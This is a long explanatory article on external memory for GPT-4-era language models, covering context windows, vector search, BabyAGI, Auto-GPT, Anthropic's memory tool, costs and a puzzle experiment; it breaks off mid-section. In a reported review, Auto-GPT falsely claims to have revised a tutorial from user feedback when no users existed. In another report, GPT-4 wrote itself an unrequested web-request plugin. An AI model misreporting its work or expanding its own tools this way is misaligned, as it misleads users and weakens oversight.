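# External Memory for GPT-4-Era Language Models: How It Is Built, What It Adds, and Whether It Leads to General Intelligence

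## What GPT-4 could not remember, and how outside storage works

External memory for a large language model is text or data that software stores outside the model and adds to its input when a task requires it. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. OpenAI released GPT-4, one of the most capable models of its day, in March 2023. It kept nothing from one conversation to the next, so users had to explain a project again in each new conversation. From that spring on, hobbyists, researchers and companies connected GPT-4 and similar models to software that saves notes, searches them and adds the useful ones to the next request.

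According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, some people expected this kind of wrapping to improve so fast that it might even produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do. The site adds that this has not happened yet. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) also presents memory, tools and decision loops as a path towards "language-based general intelligence". How far stored notes could move a model towards general intelligence depends on which parts of the system they change.

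### A fresh start at every call

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Training sets the weights, and chatting with the model afterward does not change them, however many people use it. Customers could not change the weights of the larger GPT-4 either. According to Microsoft's catalogue entry for *gpt-4-32k*, they can run the model but cannot fine-tune it, which would mean training it further on their own examples.

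Nothing else carries over automatically from one request to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request as "independent and stateless" and uses a knock-knock joke to show how a program can resend the earlier messages. To get the next line, the program sends the opening "knock knock", the model's earlier "Who's there?" and the new word "Orange", all in one request. If it sent only "Orange", the model would not have the earlier lines of the joke. Chat products resend the history without the user seeing it, which is why a chatbot seems to remember what the user typed ten minutes ago. OpenAI now offers to keep the history on its own servers, but it still counts the earlier text as input and bills for it.

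All of that text has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word, and the model's reply also counts toward the limit. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page gives a window of 8,192 tokens, about 6,000 words. A larger version took 32,768. Pike (2023), in *32K of Context in Your Pocket*, a blog post from launch week, called that "whopping" and described OpenAI staff demonstrating it by pasting in programming documentation and the US tax code. A larger window only delays the problem, because a conversation that keeps going will eventually run out of tokens, as Microsoft (2023) warned developers that August.

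Context windows then grew quickly. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro three months later, and two million for xAI's Grok 4.20 in February 2026. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, has 128,000. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the launch version of GPT-4.

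### From the store to the prompt and back

The software around a model is called its scaffold. AISafety.info defines a scaffold as code that extends what a model can do without changing its internals, or as any structure that calls a model as a subroutine. Suppose a scaffold runs a restaurant-booking assistant. In March a user named Maya mentions that she is allergic to peanuts, and in May she returns and asks for a table for Saturday.

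1. Write. In March the scaffold saves a line, "Maya is allergic to peanuts", to a file or database, with the date. Some scaffolds save whole conversations, while others ask the model which lines are worth keeping.
2. Select. In May a new session begins, with an empty window. The scaffold takes Maya's request and searches the store for notes that bear on it.
3. Insert. It pastes those notes into the prompt, next to its standing instructions and Maya's new message.
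4. Generate. The model receives the whole prompt and continues it. The allergy is now simply part of the text, exactly as if Maya had typed it a moment ago.
5. Act. The reply may be a tool call, meaning a reply in a fixed format that the scaffold carries out as a command, such as a search of restaurant menus. The scaffold adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.
6. Write again. The scaffold saves what came of it: where Maya ate, and that she found the place too loud.

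A model that runs in a loop like this, taking actions and receiving their results, is an agent. Only step 4 has to involve the model. The rest can be plain programming, although a builder may let the model make some of the decisions. In MemGPT, a system from later in 2023, for example, the model managed its own context window.

The loop can fail at several points. Maya's allergy may never have been saved, the search may have missed the note, or the model may have overlooked the note in its prompt. A wrong answer alone therefore gives little evidence of which part failed.

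Designs differ most in how they select stored text. A scaffold can skip selection and paste in the entire file. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a mixture of approaches. The coding agent Claude Code gets its standing notes in full at the start and finds other files while it works, by name or by searching their text. Looking files up during the task is slower than fetching them beforehand, but it avoids relying on an outdated index. For bigger collections, OpenAI lists keyword search, structured database queries (for every booking since 1 May, say) and semantic search in a vector database.

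### Vector search on three sentences

Semantic search, or vector search, helps when the question and the note use different words. "Which foods are off limits for her?" shares no words with "Maya is allergic to peanuts", so a keyword search would find nothing. Vector search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A separate model produces them so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, which have no plain meaning individually. To show the arithmetic, this example uses two invented numbers, the first loosely tracking food and the second housing.

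| Text | Embedding | Dot product with the question | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question: Which foods are off limits for her? | (4, 1) | | |
| Maya is allergic to peanuts. | (3, 1) | 13 | 0.997 |
| Maya's rent is due on Friday. | (1, 4) | 8 | 0.471 |
| Maya took her landlord to lunch. | (5, 5) | 25 | 0.857 |

Each pair of numbers is an arrow on a sheet of graph paper, and the search measures how closely two arrows point the same way. For a question *q* and a note *n*, the cosine of the angle between them is

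$$\cos(q,n)=\frac{q_1n_1+q_2n_2}{\sqrt{q_1^2+q_2^2}\;\sqrt{n_1^2+n_2^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the peanut note, the top line, called the dot product, is 4×3 + 1×1 = 13. The lengths are √17 and √10, and 13 divided by their product is 0.997. Without dividing by the lengths, the landlord's lunch would have ranked first merely because its arrow is long.

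A scaffold that retrieves only the best match gets the note about peanuts. If it retrieves the best two, it also gets the note about the landlord, which is irrelevant to choosing a menu. The formula also doesn't account for a note's date or whether it is true. If a doctor tells Maya in June that she can eat peanuts after all, and the scaffold saves that too, the old and new notes will probably have very similar embeddings, and the search may well return the outdated one.

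### Training, examples in the prompt, and summaries

People also say that a model "learns" or "remembers" when no outside store is involved. Training, including fine-tuning, changes the model's weights. The model can then use what it learned at every call without taking up room in the window, but nobody can open the weights and correct one line, as they can with a file. Sumers and colleagues call storing language "cheaper and quicker than parameter updates" (parameters are the weights). Builders can also combine the two methods. Sumers and colleagues cite XTX, a game-playing agent that stored its high-scoring games and periodically trained a small language model on them.

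A model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If the prompt contains twenty customer complaints, each labeled with the right department, the model will usually sort the twenty-first correctly. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect is lost when the session ends unless a scaffold saves the examples and inserts them again next time.

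Summarising comes closest to external memory. When a conversation nears the limit of the window, a scaffold can have the model summarise it and then start a new window from the summary. This is called compaction. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the summary keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs and drops redundant tool output, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. The weakness is that the summary has to be written before it is clear which details will matter, and the new window lacks any detail the summary left out, even if it turns out to be crucial an hour later. Notes in an outside store can last through many such restarts. Anthropic's example is a Claude model playing Pokémon, which kept maps and running tallies in its notes, including that it had trained for 1,234 steps and its Pikachu had gained eight levels. A summary that a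 scaffold saves to disk and reads back next week is also external memory by any reasonable definition, so there is no sharp line between the two methods.

### Four kinds of memory

In 2023, builders had no standard names for the things they stored. Sumers and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary in their paper "Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" (CoALA). They took much of it from Soar, a decades-old architecture that imitates human cognition with explicit rules. Soar's designers had borrowed from psychology.

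In CoALA, working memory holds what the agent needs for the current step, such as its goal. It covers slightly more than the context window, because the scaffold keeps it as data between calls and builds each prompt from part of it. Episodic memory holds experiences. In Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation, each character had a record of past events, and the software retrieved the relevant ones.

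Semantic memory holds facts about the world and about the agent itself. Reflexion, a system in which a model reviews its own failed attempts, saved notes such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen" for the next try. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things. For example, Voyager, a GPT-4 agent that played Minecraft, kept a library of working programs. CoALA also counts the model's weights and the agent's own code as procedural memory. Sumers and colleagues thought it much riskier to let an agent write to procedural memory than to let it save facts, because a bad entry can introduce bugs or let the agent get around its designers' intentions.

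In CoALA's terms, the selecting and inserting steps of the loop above are "retrieval" from long-term into working memory, generating is "reasoning", and writing to the store is "learning". A restaurant search is "grounding", which means interacting with the outside world. Before each action, an agent may retrieve and reason several times to propose and compare options.

Three years later, *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference for agent memory. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) still sorts current systems by CoALA's categories and notes that procedural memory has received the least explicit treatment. The categories are less distinct than their names suggest. *Procedural Graphs* files Reflexion under episodic memory, whereas Sumers and colleagues treat its notes as semantic. Both labels fit, since the note about the dishwasher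 is a fact learned from experience.

*The Missing Knowledge Layer* makes a more practical objection, that CoALA distinguishes facts from experiences but has no separate rules for keeping them. A fact should stay until newer evidence replaces it, while an experience should fade unless it becomes part of a lasting pattern. Maya's allergy should still be in the store in ten years if no doctor has said otherwise, but the noisy restaurant probably should not.

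### Why a longer window does not replace the store

A diary of 200 words a day comes to about 97,000 tokens a year. That is about twelve times what the standard GPT-4 could process at once at launch, but less than a tenth of a million-token context window. If a whole year fits in the larger window, why do people still use external storage?

A context window of any size is empty when a session begins, so saved notes have to be stored elsewhere between sessions. A long window might remove the need to select among them, because if everything is pasted in, no search can miss the right page. For a small store, that is often the sensible choice. With a large one, the model has to find the right page within the window itself, and models are worse at this than their advertised limits suggest.

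*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the classic demonstration that a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant passage sits in the prompt. For each of 2,655 real Google queries, the researchers gave the model a set of short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. With twenty passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the cheaper OpenAI model of the time, answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages at all it answered 56.1% correctly, slightly more than when the right passage was tenth. Given only the right passage, it reached 88.3%, a fair estimate of its accuracy with perfect selection.

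A version of the same model with a context window four times as large produced almost the same curve, so the larger window had not improved its use of the text. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 500 of the questions because of the cost. It scored higher than the other models, but its accuracy also dropped when the answer was in the middle of the text.

These are old models, and newer ones do far better at the simplest version of the task. *SCOUT* (2026) notes that leading models find a single planted sentence in a long text almost perfectly, which creates the illusion that the problem is solved. Models still have trouble when the answer is only implicit or is scattered across the text. Ordinary document questions also get harder with length. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median accuracy loss across 26 models was 10.4 percentage points when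 the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, though one model lost none. Most of the models also made up more answers about things that did not appear in the documents.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the widest recent test, ran 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. On average, a model's combined score was 24.3% lower over the full range than over lengths up to 128,000 tokens. On a retrieval test that scatters eight linked items through a text, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 88.2 to 47.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85.0 to 49.7, but both stayed near 98 at learning a task from examples in the prompt. The test software cut the middle out of any text longer than a model's window, so some of the average drop comes from short windows rather than poor use of long ones.

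Anthropic's explanation starts with the design of these models, which lets every token affect every other. A text of *n* tokens has *n*² such pairs, so a text ten times as long has a hundred times as many. The models have also seen far fewer long texts than short ones in training. The guide reports no experiment that isolates the cause. Anthropic advises finding the smallest set of useful tokens for the job, and expects this advice to hold for windows of all sizes for the foreseeable future.

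That may be too strong for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6, which accepts up to a million tokens, lost only 8.5% in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. Pasting a whole year's diary into a model like that may reduce accuracy only slightly, although the model then has to process all of it at every call. People who built on GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 had room for 6,000 words, including the reply, so they had to choose what to include.

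## How individuals built memory for GPT-4, and what it cost

In the weeks after GPT-4's release, programmers with early access began publishing small, free programs that let it keep notes. In some programs, GPT-4 searched the notes itself. Others used a vector database for the search, which for a while seemed the obvious choice.

### GPTChat: asking a second conversation

GPTChat, by the programmer Ian Kent, gave GPT-4 one command for storing a fact and another for recalling one. The main conversation did not contain the stored facts. Kent explained on Reddit, as ian-kent, that a recall command made the program open a second GPT conversation containing every stored memory and the recall request. If a user had mentioned a dog and two cats and later asked how much pet food to buy, GPT would pick out the line about the animals in the second conversation and use it to answer in the first.

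A language model can connect "pet food" with "two cats" without embeddings and combine several notes into one answer. But all the memories had to fit into the second conversation's window, along with the request and the reply. At 20 tokens a note, with 500 tokens set aside for everything else, GPT-4's 8,192-token window held about 380 notes. Recall also got more expensive as the store grew. Pike put the cost of filling GPT-4's window once at 24 cents.

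To get past the limit, Kent considered giving each memory a half-life that would restart whenever someone stored or recalled a related idea, so that unused memories would eventually disappear. He also thought of having GPT label the memories by topic, so that the second conversation would need only the relevant group. Other Reddit users told him to use a vector database, which he hadn't heard of.

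GPT-4 could also extend GPTChat by writing plugins, small programs it could then call. In the project's README, *GPTChat*, Kent (2023) gives the example of a plugin that generates two random numbers and adds them, since GPT-4 was bad at both. In one experiment GPT-4 wrote itself a general-purpose plugin for making web requests, and Kent deleted it. By default, GPTChat asks the user to approve any code GPT-4 has written before running it. Letting a model write code for itself carries the kind of risk that worried Sumers and colleagues about procedural memory.

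Another experimenter did the scaffold's work by hand, copying text between GPT-4 in one browser tab and text-davinci-003 in another. The second, an older OpenAI model, was meant to supply impulses and ideas. GPT-4's long-term memory was a list of facts in its standing instructions, and the experimenter added new ones when GPT-4 asked. GPT-4 took the older model's suggestions too literally. It seemed to accept a correction but didn't ask to save a reminder, and in a later exchange it still gave the suggestions too much weight. The experimenter and GPT-4 then wrote a Python script to replace the copying, but every restart to fix a bug erased the message history.

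### BabyAGI and its task list

Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traced the best-known of the small agents to Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle who described himself as primarily an investor rather than a software developer. Nakajima had seen people use ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wanted to automate the whole company. A friend came up with the name BabyAGI. The published script had 105 lines of code, and it repeated four steps indefinitely:

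1. Take the first task off the list.
2. Send it to the OpenAI model with the overall objective and related results from earlier tasks, which the script fetched from Pinecone, a commercial vector database.
3. Save the new result in Pinecone.
4. Have the model propose further tasks in light of that result, then have it put the list in order.

Nakajima's first version could only write about its tasks, not carry them out. Other developers soon added tools. According to the documentation for LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a version built on a popular toolkit for chaining model calls, the program produces a task list but no concrete results if it has no tools. That version can also stop when the list is empty or after a set number of rounds.

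A reviewer for Tom's Hardware asked BabyAGI for five Windows 11 tutorials. It listed five, wrote the first, then replaced the list and started again at number one, sometimes on a topic it had covered two steps earlier. Although BabyAGI had a vector database, it seemed to the reviewer to have no memory of what it had done moments before.

The original script suggests an explanation. It passed earlier results to the step that carried out tasks. The step that proposed new tasks received the objective, the latest result and the tasks still waiting, but no list of finished ones. It could therefore propose an old topic again even though the finished tutorial was stored in Pinecone. If the reviewer's version worked the same way, adding a list of completed titles to that step's prompt would probably have helped more than improving the search.

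### Auto-GPT drops its databases

Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small software company in Edinburgh, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. It could search the web, handle files and run code. At each step it printed its reasoning, a plan, some self-criticism and the next command, and by default it waited for the user's approval.

Auto-GPT also let users choose where to keep its memory. A copy of its code lists a local file, no memory, and four outside databases: Redis, Pinecone, Weaviate and Milvus. The usual reason for wanting a database was the limited size of the context window. According to the documentation for AgentGPT, a similar agent that ran in a web browser, agents tended to forget their earlier actions after a few loops because their memory was only as large as that window.

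By 5 June the Auto-GPT developers had removed the databases. Weaviate (2023), the company behind one of them, told its users that the removal was temporary while the developers reworked their code. The developers were less definite, writing in AutoGPT's *Memory* that work on the memory system had "rendered incompatible" all four databases and that whether support would return was "subject to discussion". Auto-GPT was left with a JSON file, an ordinary text file with a fixed layout.

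Xiao (2023) had argued in April, in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, that the databases were unnecessary. Xiao, who founded the search software company Jina AI, was not opposed to vector search itself. He argued that because every step cost money, an agent would rarely build up more than a few thousand memories. Comparing a question with 10,000 stored embeddings one by one took less than a second, while each GPT-4 call took about ten seconds. The developers cited compatibility rather than Xiao's argument. A program can still do vector search without a database by comparing embeddings kept in a file.

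According to the documentation, Auto-GPT erased its stored memory at startup with every storage option except Redis, and Redis users had to change a setting to keep theirs. For most users, then, the "long-term memory" lasted only for a single run. The documentation also describes a way to load files into memory before a run, with a warning that it was broken in version 0.4.7 and possibly earlier versions.

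### What people got for their money

Kahn collected favourable reports from people who had posted videos of agents finding sales prospects, and from others who had used agents to research products, prepare for podcasts, and write and test software. But the Tom's Hardware reviewer spent a couple of weeks with both programs and could not find one practical use they handled well.

That reviewer's best session with Auto-GPT took 45 minutes and dozens of steps, and produced a three-page website for an invented company. Auto-GPT wrote a privacy policy listing the user data the company might collect, although the instructions said it collected none. In another session, Auto-GPT said it would test a tutorial on a group of users, and about ten seconds later it reported that it had revised the text in response to their feedback, although there were no users. An agent that stores a false claim like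 that may later retrieve it as a fact, and a better search would make this more likely.

Xiao estimated the bills. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. If a step filled 8,000 tokens, 80% of them input, then

$$6.4\times\$0.03+1.6\times\$0.06=\$0.288$$

Xiao thought a small task, such as finding a Christmas recipe, would normally take 50 steps and so cost $14.40. Finding a Thanksgiving recipe the next day would cost another $14.40, because Auto-GPT could not save the successful sequence of steps and rerun it for a different holiday. He also pointed to users whose agents had been stuck in loops all night.

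His figure is on the high side because it assumes a full window at every step. The Tom's Hardware reviewer estimated that a request might cost only a fraction of a cent. GPT-3.5-turbo, which both agents could also use, cost about a fifteenth as much as GPT-4 for input. Still, Analytics India Magazine quoted a disappointed user who had spent $10 and got nothing for it, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental charges were the most immediate risk. In disclaimers reported by Lifehacker Australia, Richards warned that Auto-GPT was an experiment, that it was "quite expensive to run", and that it might do badly at complex business tasks. He asked anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

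Almost all of this evidence is anecdotal. The successes come mostly from enthusiasts' posts, and the failures from a few reviewers and forum users who tried different tasks with different settings. Auto-GPT's no-memory option made it easy to run the same tasks with and without a store, but none of these accounts includes that comparison. They show what kinds of things went wrong, but not how often or whether memory helped. Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*, a copy of the project's current README, records that Nakajima has moved the 2023 original to an archive.

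### A minimal build

The useful core of these programs is short. The version below, in pseudo-code, keeps everything in one file and needs no database.

```
store = load("memory.json")      # pieces of text with embeddings and dates

function remember(text):
    for piece in split(text, 500 tokens):
        add (piece, embed(piece), today) to store
    save(store, "memory.json")

function recall(question):
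    q = embed(question)
    sort store by cosine(q, piece's embedding), highest first
    return the first 2 pieces

repeat:
    question = read_from_user()
    notes    = recall(question)
    answer   = call_model(instructions + notes + recent_messages + question)
    show(answer)
    remember(question + answer)
```

`embed` and `call_model` send requests to a provider such as OpenAI, and the rest runs on the user's computer. Replacing `read_from_user` with a task list that the model rewrites after each answer would turn the program into something like BabyAGI.

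Plain vector search doesn't check whether a note is true or out of date. A more careful builder would print the stored date beside each note in the prompt, so the model could at least identify the newer of two conflicting notes.

### The price of a million tokens

If the file contains a million tokens of old conversation, about as much text as ten years of the diary in the previous section, it splits into 2,000 pieces of 500 tokens each. By Xiao's figures, comparing a question with all of them takes well under a second.

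Embedding the text is a small, one-time cost. The Decoder reported that OpenAI cut the price of its standard embedding model by 75% in June 2023, from 40 cents to 10 cents per million tokens.

Using the memories costs more over time. Two retrieved pieces add 1,000 tokens to each prompt, which costs 3 cents with GPT-4. Someone who asked ten questions a day would pay about $110 a year for those tokens alone. A 500-token answer costs another 3 cents, and the instructions and recent messages add to the cost.

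GPT-4 could not have read the whole file at once. A user would have had to split its million tokens into 123 parts to fit the window, even without leaving room for a question or a reply. Asking one question about every part would have taken about 20 minutes at ten seconds a call, and the input would have cost $30. The larger version of GPT-4 would have needed 31 parts, and the input would have cost about $60 at Pike's price of $1.92 for a full window.

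Later models made both approaches cheaper. OpenAI still lists GPT-4 at its 2023 price of $30 per million input tokens. Its *GPT-4 Turbo* page lists that model at $10, and its *ChatGPT-4o* page lists the closely related GPT-4o at $2.50.

| Model | Adding 1,000 retrieved tokens to one prompt | Reading all million tokens once | Windows needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 cents | $30.00 | 123 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 cent | $10.00 | 8 |
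| GPT-4o | 0.25 cents | $2.50 | 8 |

With GPT-4o, the person who asks ten questions a day pays about $9 a year for the retrieved notes. With GPT-4o mini, at 15 cents per million tokens, the same notes cost about 55 cents a year. OpenAI's newer small embedding model is also cheaper than the old one, so embedding the whole file now costs less than 10 cents.

These prices are for GPT-4-era models, and the flagships of late 2026 have their own. But at any flat price per token, reading a million tokens costs a thousand times as much as reading a thousand, so asking one question with the whole file costs as much as asking a thousand with retrieved notes.

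### Back to plain files

Keeping a model's memory in text files is also an old idea for this field. In September 2023, a ChatGPT user posted instructions for the model to add a three-sentence summary to a file called Memory.txt after every three exchanges, and to read the whole file when asked to search its memory. Two years later, Anthropic built a more careful version into its product.

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers, describes a design that gives Claude a folder and six commands: view, create, replace text, insert, delete and rename. Claude issues the commands as tool calls, and the developer's own program carries them out, so the developer controls where the files are stored. In Anthropic's example, a user wants help answering a customer's complaint. Claude lists the folder, finds one file of customer service guidelines and another on refunds, opens the guidelines and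 follows them in its reply. Claude picks the file by its name, without using embeddings.

When the tool is on, Claude also receives instructions to check the folder before doing anything else and to record its progress as it works. They include the warning "ASSUME INTERRUPTION: Your context window might be reset at any moment". For software projects that span many sessions, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and a checklist of features. Each later session should start by reading both and end by updating the log. Claude should tick off a feature only after testing it from start to finish. BabyAGI's planner lacked roughly this kind of log.

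Files also make corrections easier. Once Maya's doctor clears her to eat peanuts, Claude can replace the old line instead of saving a second, conflicting one. The replace command requires the exact wording and fails if that wording appears more than once in the file, so Claude has to open the file first. This works only if the model detects that the old line is wrong, and models differ a good deal in how well they keep such notes.

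A 1,000-token file costs as much to put into a prompt as 1,000 tokens from a vector search, and it has no embedding cost. But listing the folder and opening a file usually take separate model calls, and the scaffold resends the conversation so far with each one. This is cheap for a few short files. With hundreds of badly named files, Claude may open several before it finds the right one, or miss it. Anthropic advises developers to limit file sizes and delete files that have gone unopened for a long time. It also tells them to check every file path, because a malicious one could lead outside the memory folder.

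Anthropic launched the memory tool in September 2025 together with context editing, which deletes old tool results from the window. The announcement, *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, gives results from an internal test of agents doing multi-step searches. Context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and context editing with the memory tool improved it by 39%. Adding memory therefore improved performance by about 8% over context editing alone (1.39 divided by 1.29). Anthropic gave no result for the memory tool by itself, and a company's private test is weak evidence.

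### Time and energy

API prices don't show how much time and electricity a memory system uses, which matters to anyone running one on their own hardware. Omri, Gan and colleagues measured both for ten systems in *Agent Memory* (2026). Their main test had 300 questions on five conversation histories of about 360,000 tokens each. The figures below cover building the store and answering all 300 questions, using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

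| System | What it does with new text | Total time | Model calls | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embedRAG | Embeds each chunk | 14 minutes | 610 | 495 kJ |
| BM25 | Indexes the words for keyword search | 16 minutes | 300 | 582 kJ |
| HippoRAG v2 | Has a model extract facts and links them in a graph | 44 minutes | 2,743 | 1,339 kJ |
| Mem0 | Has a model extract facts and merge them with stored ones | 4.0 hours | 4,538 | 4,878 kJ |
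| A-Mem | Has a model write linked notes and revise older ones | 11.8 hours | 19,230 | 14,864 kJ |
| Letta | Lets the model manage the store through tool calls | 14.4 hours | 18,394 | 15,429 kJ |

embedRAG is essentially the pseudo-code program. Letta used about 31 times as much energy, although its total of 4.3 kilowatt-hours is still modest. The time is harder to ignore. embedRAG and BM25 built their stores in under a minute, and Letta needed more than 13 hours, because a model had to read the incoming text and decide what to do with it piece by piece. With the GPT-4 of 2023, simply having the model read a million tokens to extract facts would have cost at least $30, or 75 times the price of embedding them.

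The extra work did not improve accuracy here. BM25, a keyword method much older than language models, answered 47% of the questions correctly, more than any other system in the comparison. Omri and colleagues caution against reading too much into its good results across their wider set of tests, many of which reward exact word matches. Keyword search does worse when a question is worded differently from the note, depends on dates or requires several facts together, and BM25's lead shrank or disappeared on harder kinds of task. Omri and colleagues also had to cap Letta's tool calls, since the local models would otherwise repeat the same memory command hundreds of times.

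A memory system that is slow to build can still save time overall if it answers questions faster. Averaged over the wider set of tests, with GPT-4o mini as the model, Mem0 took 4,108 seconds to build a store and 2.2 seconds to answer a question. BM25 built its index in under a second but took 7.4 seconds per question. Mem0 saves 5.2 seconds per question, so it would take about 790 questions to make up for the build time. A company's support desk might ask that many in a morning, but someone with ten questions a day would need eleven weeks. Mem0's answers were also less accurate than BM25's.

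Pasting in the whole history was slower still, taking about 38 seconds per question with GPT-4.1 mini and histories of 360,000 tokens. Among the memory systems, the wait before an answer began ranged from about 0.1 seconds for Mem0 to 22.6 seconds for SimpleMem on identical hardware. SimpleMem plans its search and may search again for more evidence.

Slow writes can also leave a store out of date. Omri and colleagues replayed a series of linked tasks with a new session arriving every five seconds. Several systems, including Mem0 and Letta, either delayed the next session or answered it from a store that lacked the latest results. This hardly matters for one person chatting in the evening, since the program can update its notes overnight, but an agent working through hundreds of short tasks might repeat work it has just finished.

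In Letta, A-Mem and MIRIX (another system that lets a model manage the memory), each new entry triggers searches and comparisons with older ones, so token use rises faster than the length of the history. Disk use is small by comparison. A million tokens of history took up about 7 megabytes in embedRAG and 62 in HippoRAG v2. None of the systems deleted old memories by default, so whoever runs them has to do any pruning.

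## GPT-4 solving a puzzle with and without structured notes

None of the hobbyists' accounts compares the same task with and without stored notes. In 2023 Angelou, Tilli and colleagues made that comparison at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams do short research projects on AI risk. They gave GPT-4 a puzzle it could solve only by running experiments, and varied whether it kept notes and in what form.

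### Ontologies as external knowledge

The team wanted to know how much scientific work language models could do on their own. One obstacle, in their view, was that these models store knowledge implicitly and probabilistically across their weights. GPT-4 could state a fact in reply to one prompt and contradict it in reply to a slightly different one. Science needs explicit facts that people can check one at a time.

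In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of what is known in some domain, listing the things in it and the relations between them. Angelou and colleagues noted that models make up far less when the facts are in the prompt than when they have to supply them from their weights. They argued that, for many purposes, having a model write down what it has found and read it back later is more efficient and reliable than retraining it.

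This is close to what Sumers and colleagues said about language taking few resources to store, but Angelou and colleagues also predicted that notes would help more the more structured they were. In a comment under the post, a team member explained that a few paragraphs of observations would be unstructured, while a table with information about each object or demonstration would be structured. Real ontologies are usually much more complex than that.

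### The puzzle and the seven conditions

Psychologists invented the puzzle around 2000 to study how young children work out causes. A machine lights up and plays music when certain objects, called Blickets, are on top of it. The child plays with the objects and the machine, then says which objects are Blickets. *Interactive Visual Reasoning under Uncertainty* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a test for software agents. The AI Safety Camp team adapted that version into a conversation between GPT-4 and a program.

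Each puzzle had nine objects, such as a red metal cube, from a pool of 48. Between three and eight of them were Blickets, and any one Blicket switched the machine on, whatever else was on it. The program used an invented word in place of "Blicket", in case GPT-4 had picked up strategies for the test in training. Each puzzle began with four demonstrations, each with two to six random objects on the machine.

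In four of the seven conditions, GPT-4 could then run tests. The program prompted GPT-4 to indicate whether it had enough information to answer. If the reply was no, GPT-4 named a set of objects, and the program reported whether the machine came on. After ten tests, GPT-4 had to answer. Each condition had 25 trials, and a trial counted as perfect only if GPT-4 classified all nine objects correctly.

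| Condition | What GPT-4 had to work with | Perfect trials |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guess | A description of the task and no evidence | 0 of 25 |
| Demonstrations | Four demonstrations, then a forced guess | 0 of 25 |
| Demonstrations with a reminder | The same, with an instruction to rely on the demonstrations | 0 of 25 |
| Plain chat | Four demonstrations and up to ten tests, with the conversation so far in the prompt | 0 of 25 |
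| Informal notes | As in plain chat, plus an informal list of observations and inferences that GPT-4 could update after each test | 1 of 25 |
| Own format | The same, but with formal notes in whatever format GPT-4 thought ideal | 3 of 25 |
| Supplied format | The same, but with the most successful format from the own-format trials | 11 of 25 |

In the last three conditions the program put the current notes into every later prompt.

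### One puzzle by hand

In this example, the nine objects are labelled A to I, and C, F, G and I are the Blickets. Each object either is a Blicket or isn't, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible answers (ignoring the rule that there are three to eight Blickets). The table below shows how many answers remain possible after each step.

| Step | On the machine | Result | Not Blickets | Blickets | Possible answers left |
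|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | A, B, C, D | on | | | 480 |
| Demonstration 2 | E, F | on | | | 360 |
| Demonstration 3 | B, C, G, H, I | on | | | 351 |
| Demonstration 4 | A, D, E | off | A, D, E | F | 24 |
| Test 1 | B, H | off | A, B, D, E, H | C, F | 4 |
| Test 2 | A, G | on | A, B, D, E, H | C, F, G | 2 |
| Test 3 | A, I | on | A, B, D, E, H | C, F, G, I | 1 |

A result of "off" is worth much more than "on" when several untested objects are on the machine. The first demonstration rules out only the 32 answers in which none of A, B, C and D is a Blicket. If the machine had stayed off, only those 32 would have been left. Researchers who study this puzzle often measure a test by its information gain in bits:

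$$\text{gain}=\log_2\frac{\text{possible answers before}}{\text{possible answers after}}$$

By this measure the first demonstration gained 0.09 bits, and "off" would have gained 4.

The fourth demonstration shows that A, D and E are not Blickets. Since E and F together switched the machine on in the second demonstration, F must be a Blicket. Similarly, once the first test rules out B, only C can explain the first demonstration. All of this follows from the conversation alone, but GPT-4 has to go back to an old result at the right moment and combine it with a new one. With a table of objects in the prompt, E's status is already listed next to F's. GPT-4 can also use the table to plan the last two tests, since it shows that A does nothing and so can't affect the result for G or I.

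Xu and colleagues print an example conversation that shows how this goes wrong without a table. The machine stayed off with only object 3 on it, which ruled object 3 out. The GPT model left object 3 out of its next answer but named it again in three of the following four rounds, even though the evidence was still in the conversation.

If single objects may be tested, GPT-4 could also have solved every puzzle without clever inference by putting each object on the machine alone. That takes nine tests, one fewer than it had. The best result in the experiment, 44%, was therefore far below what was possible.

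### Does success rise with structure?

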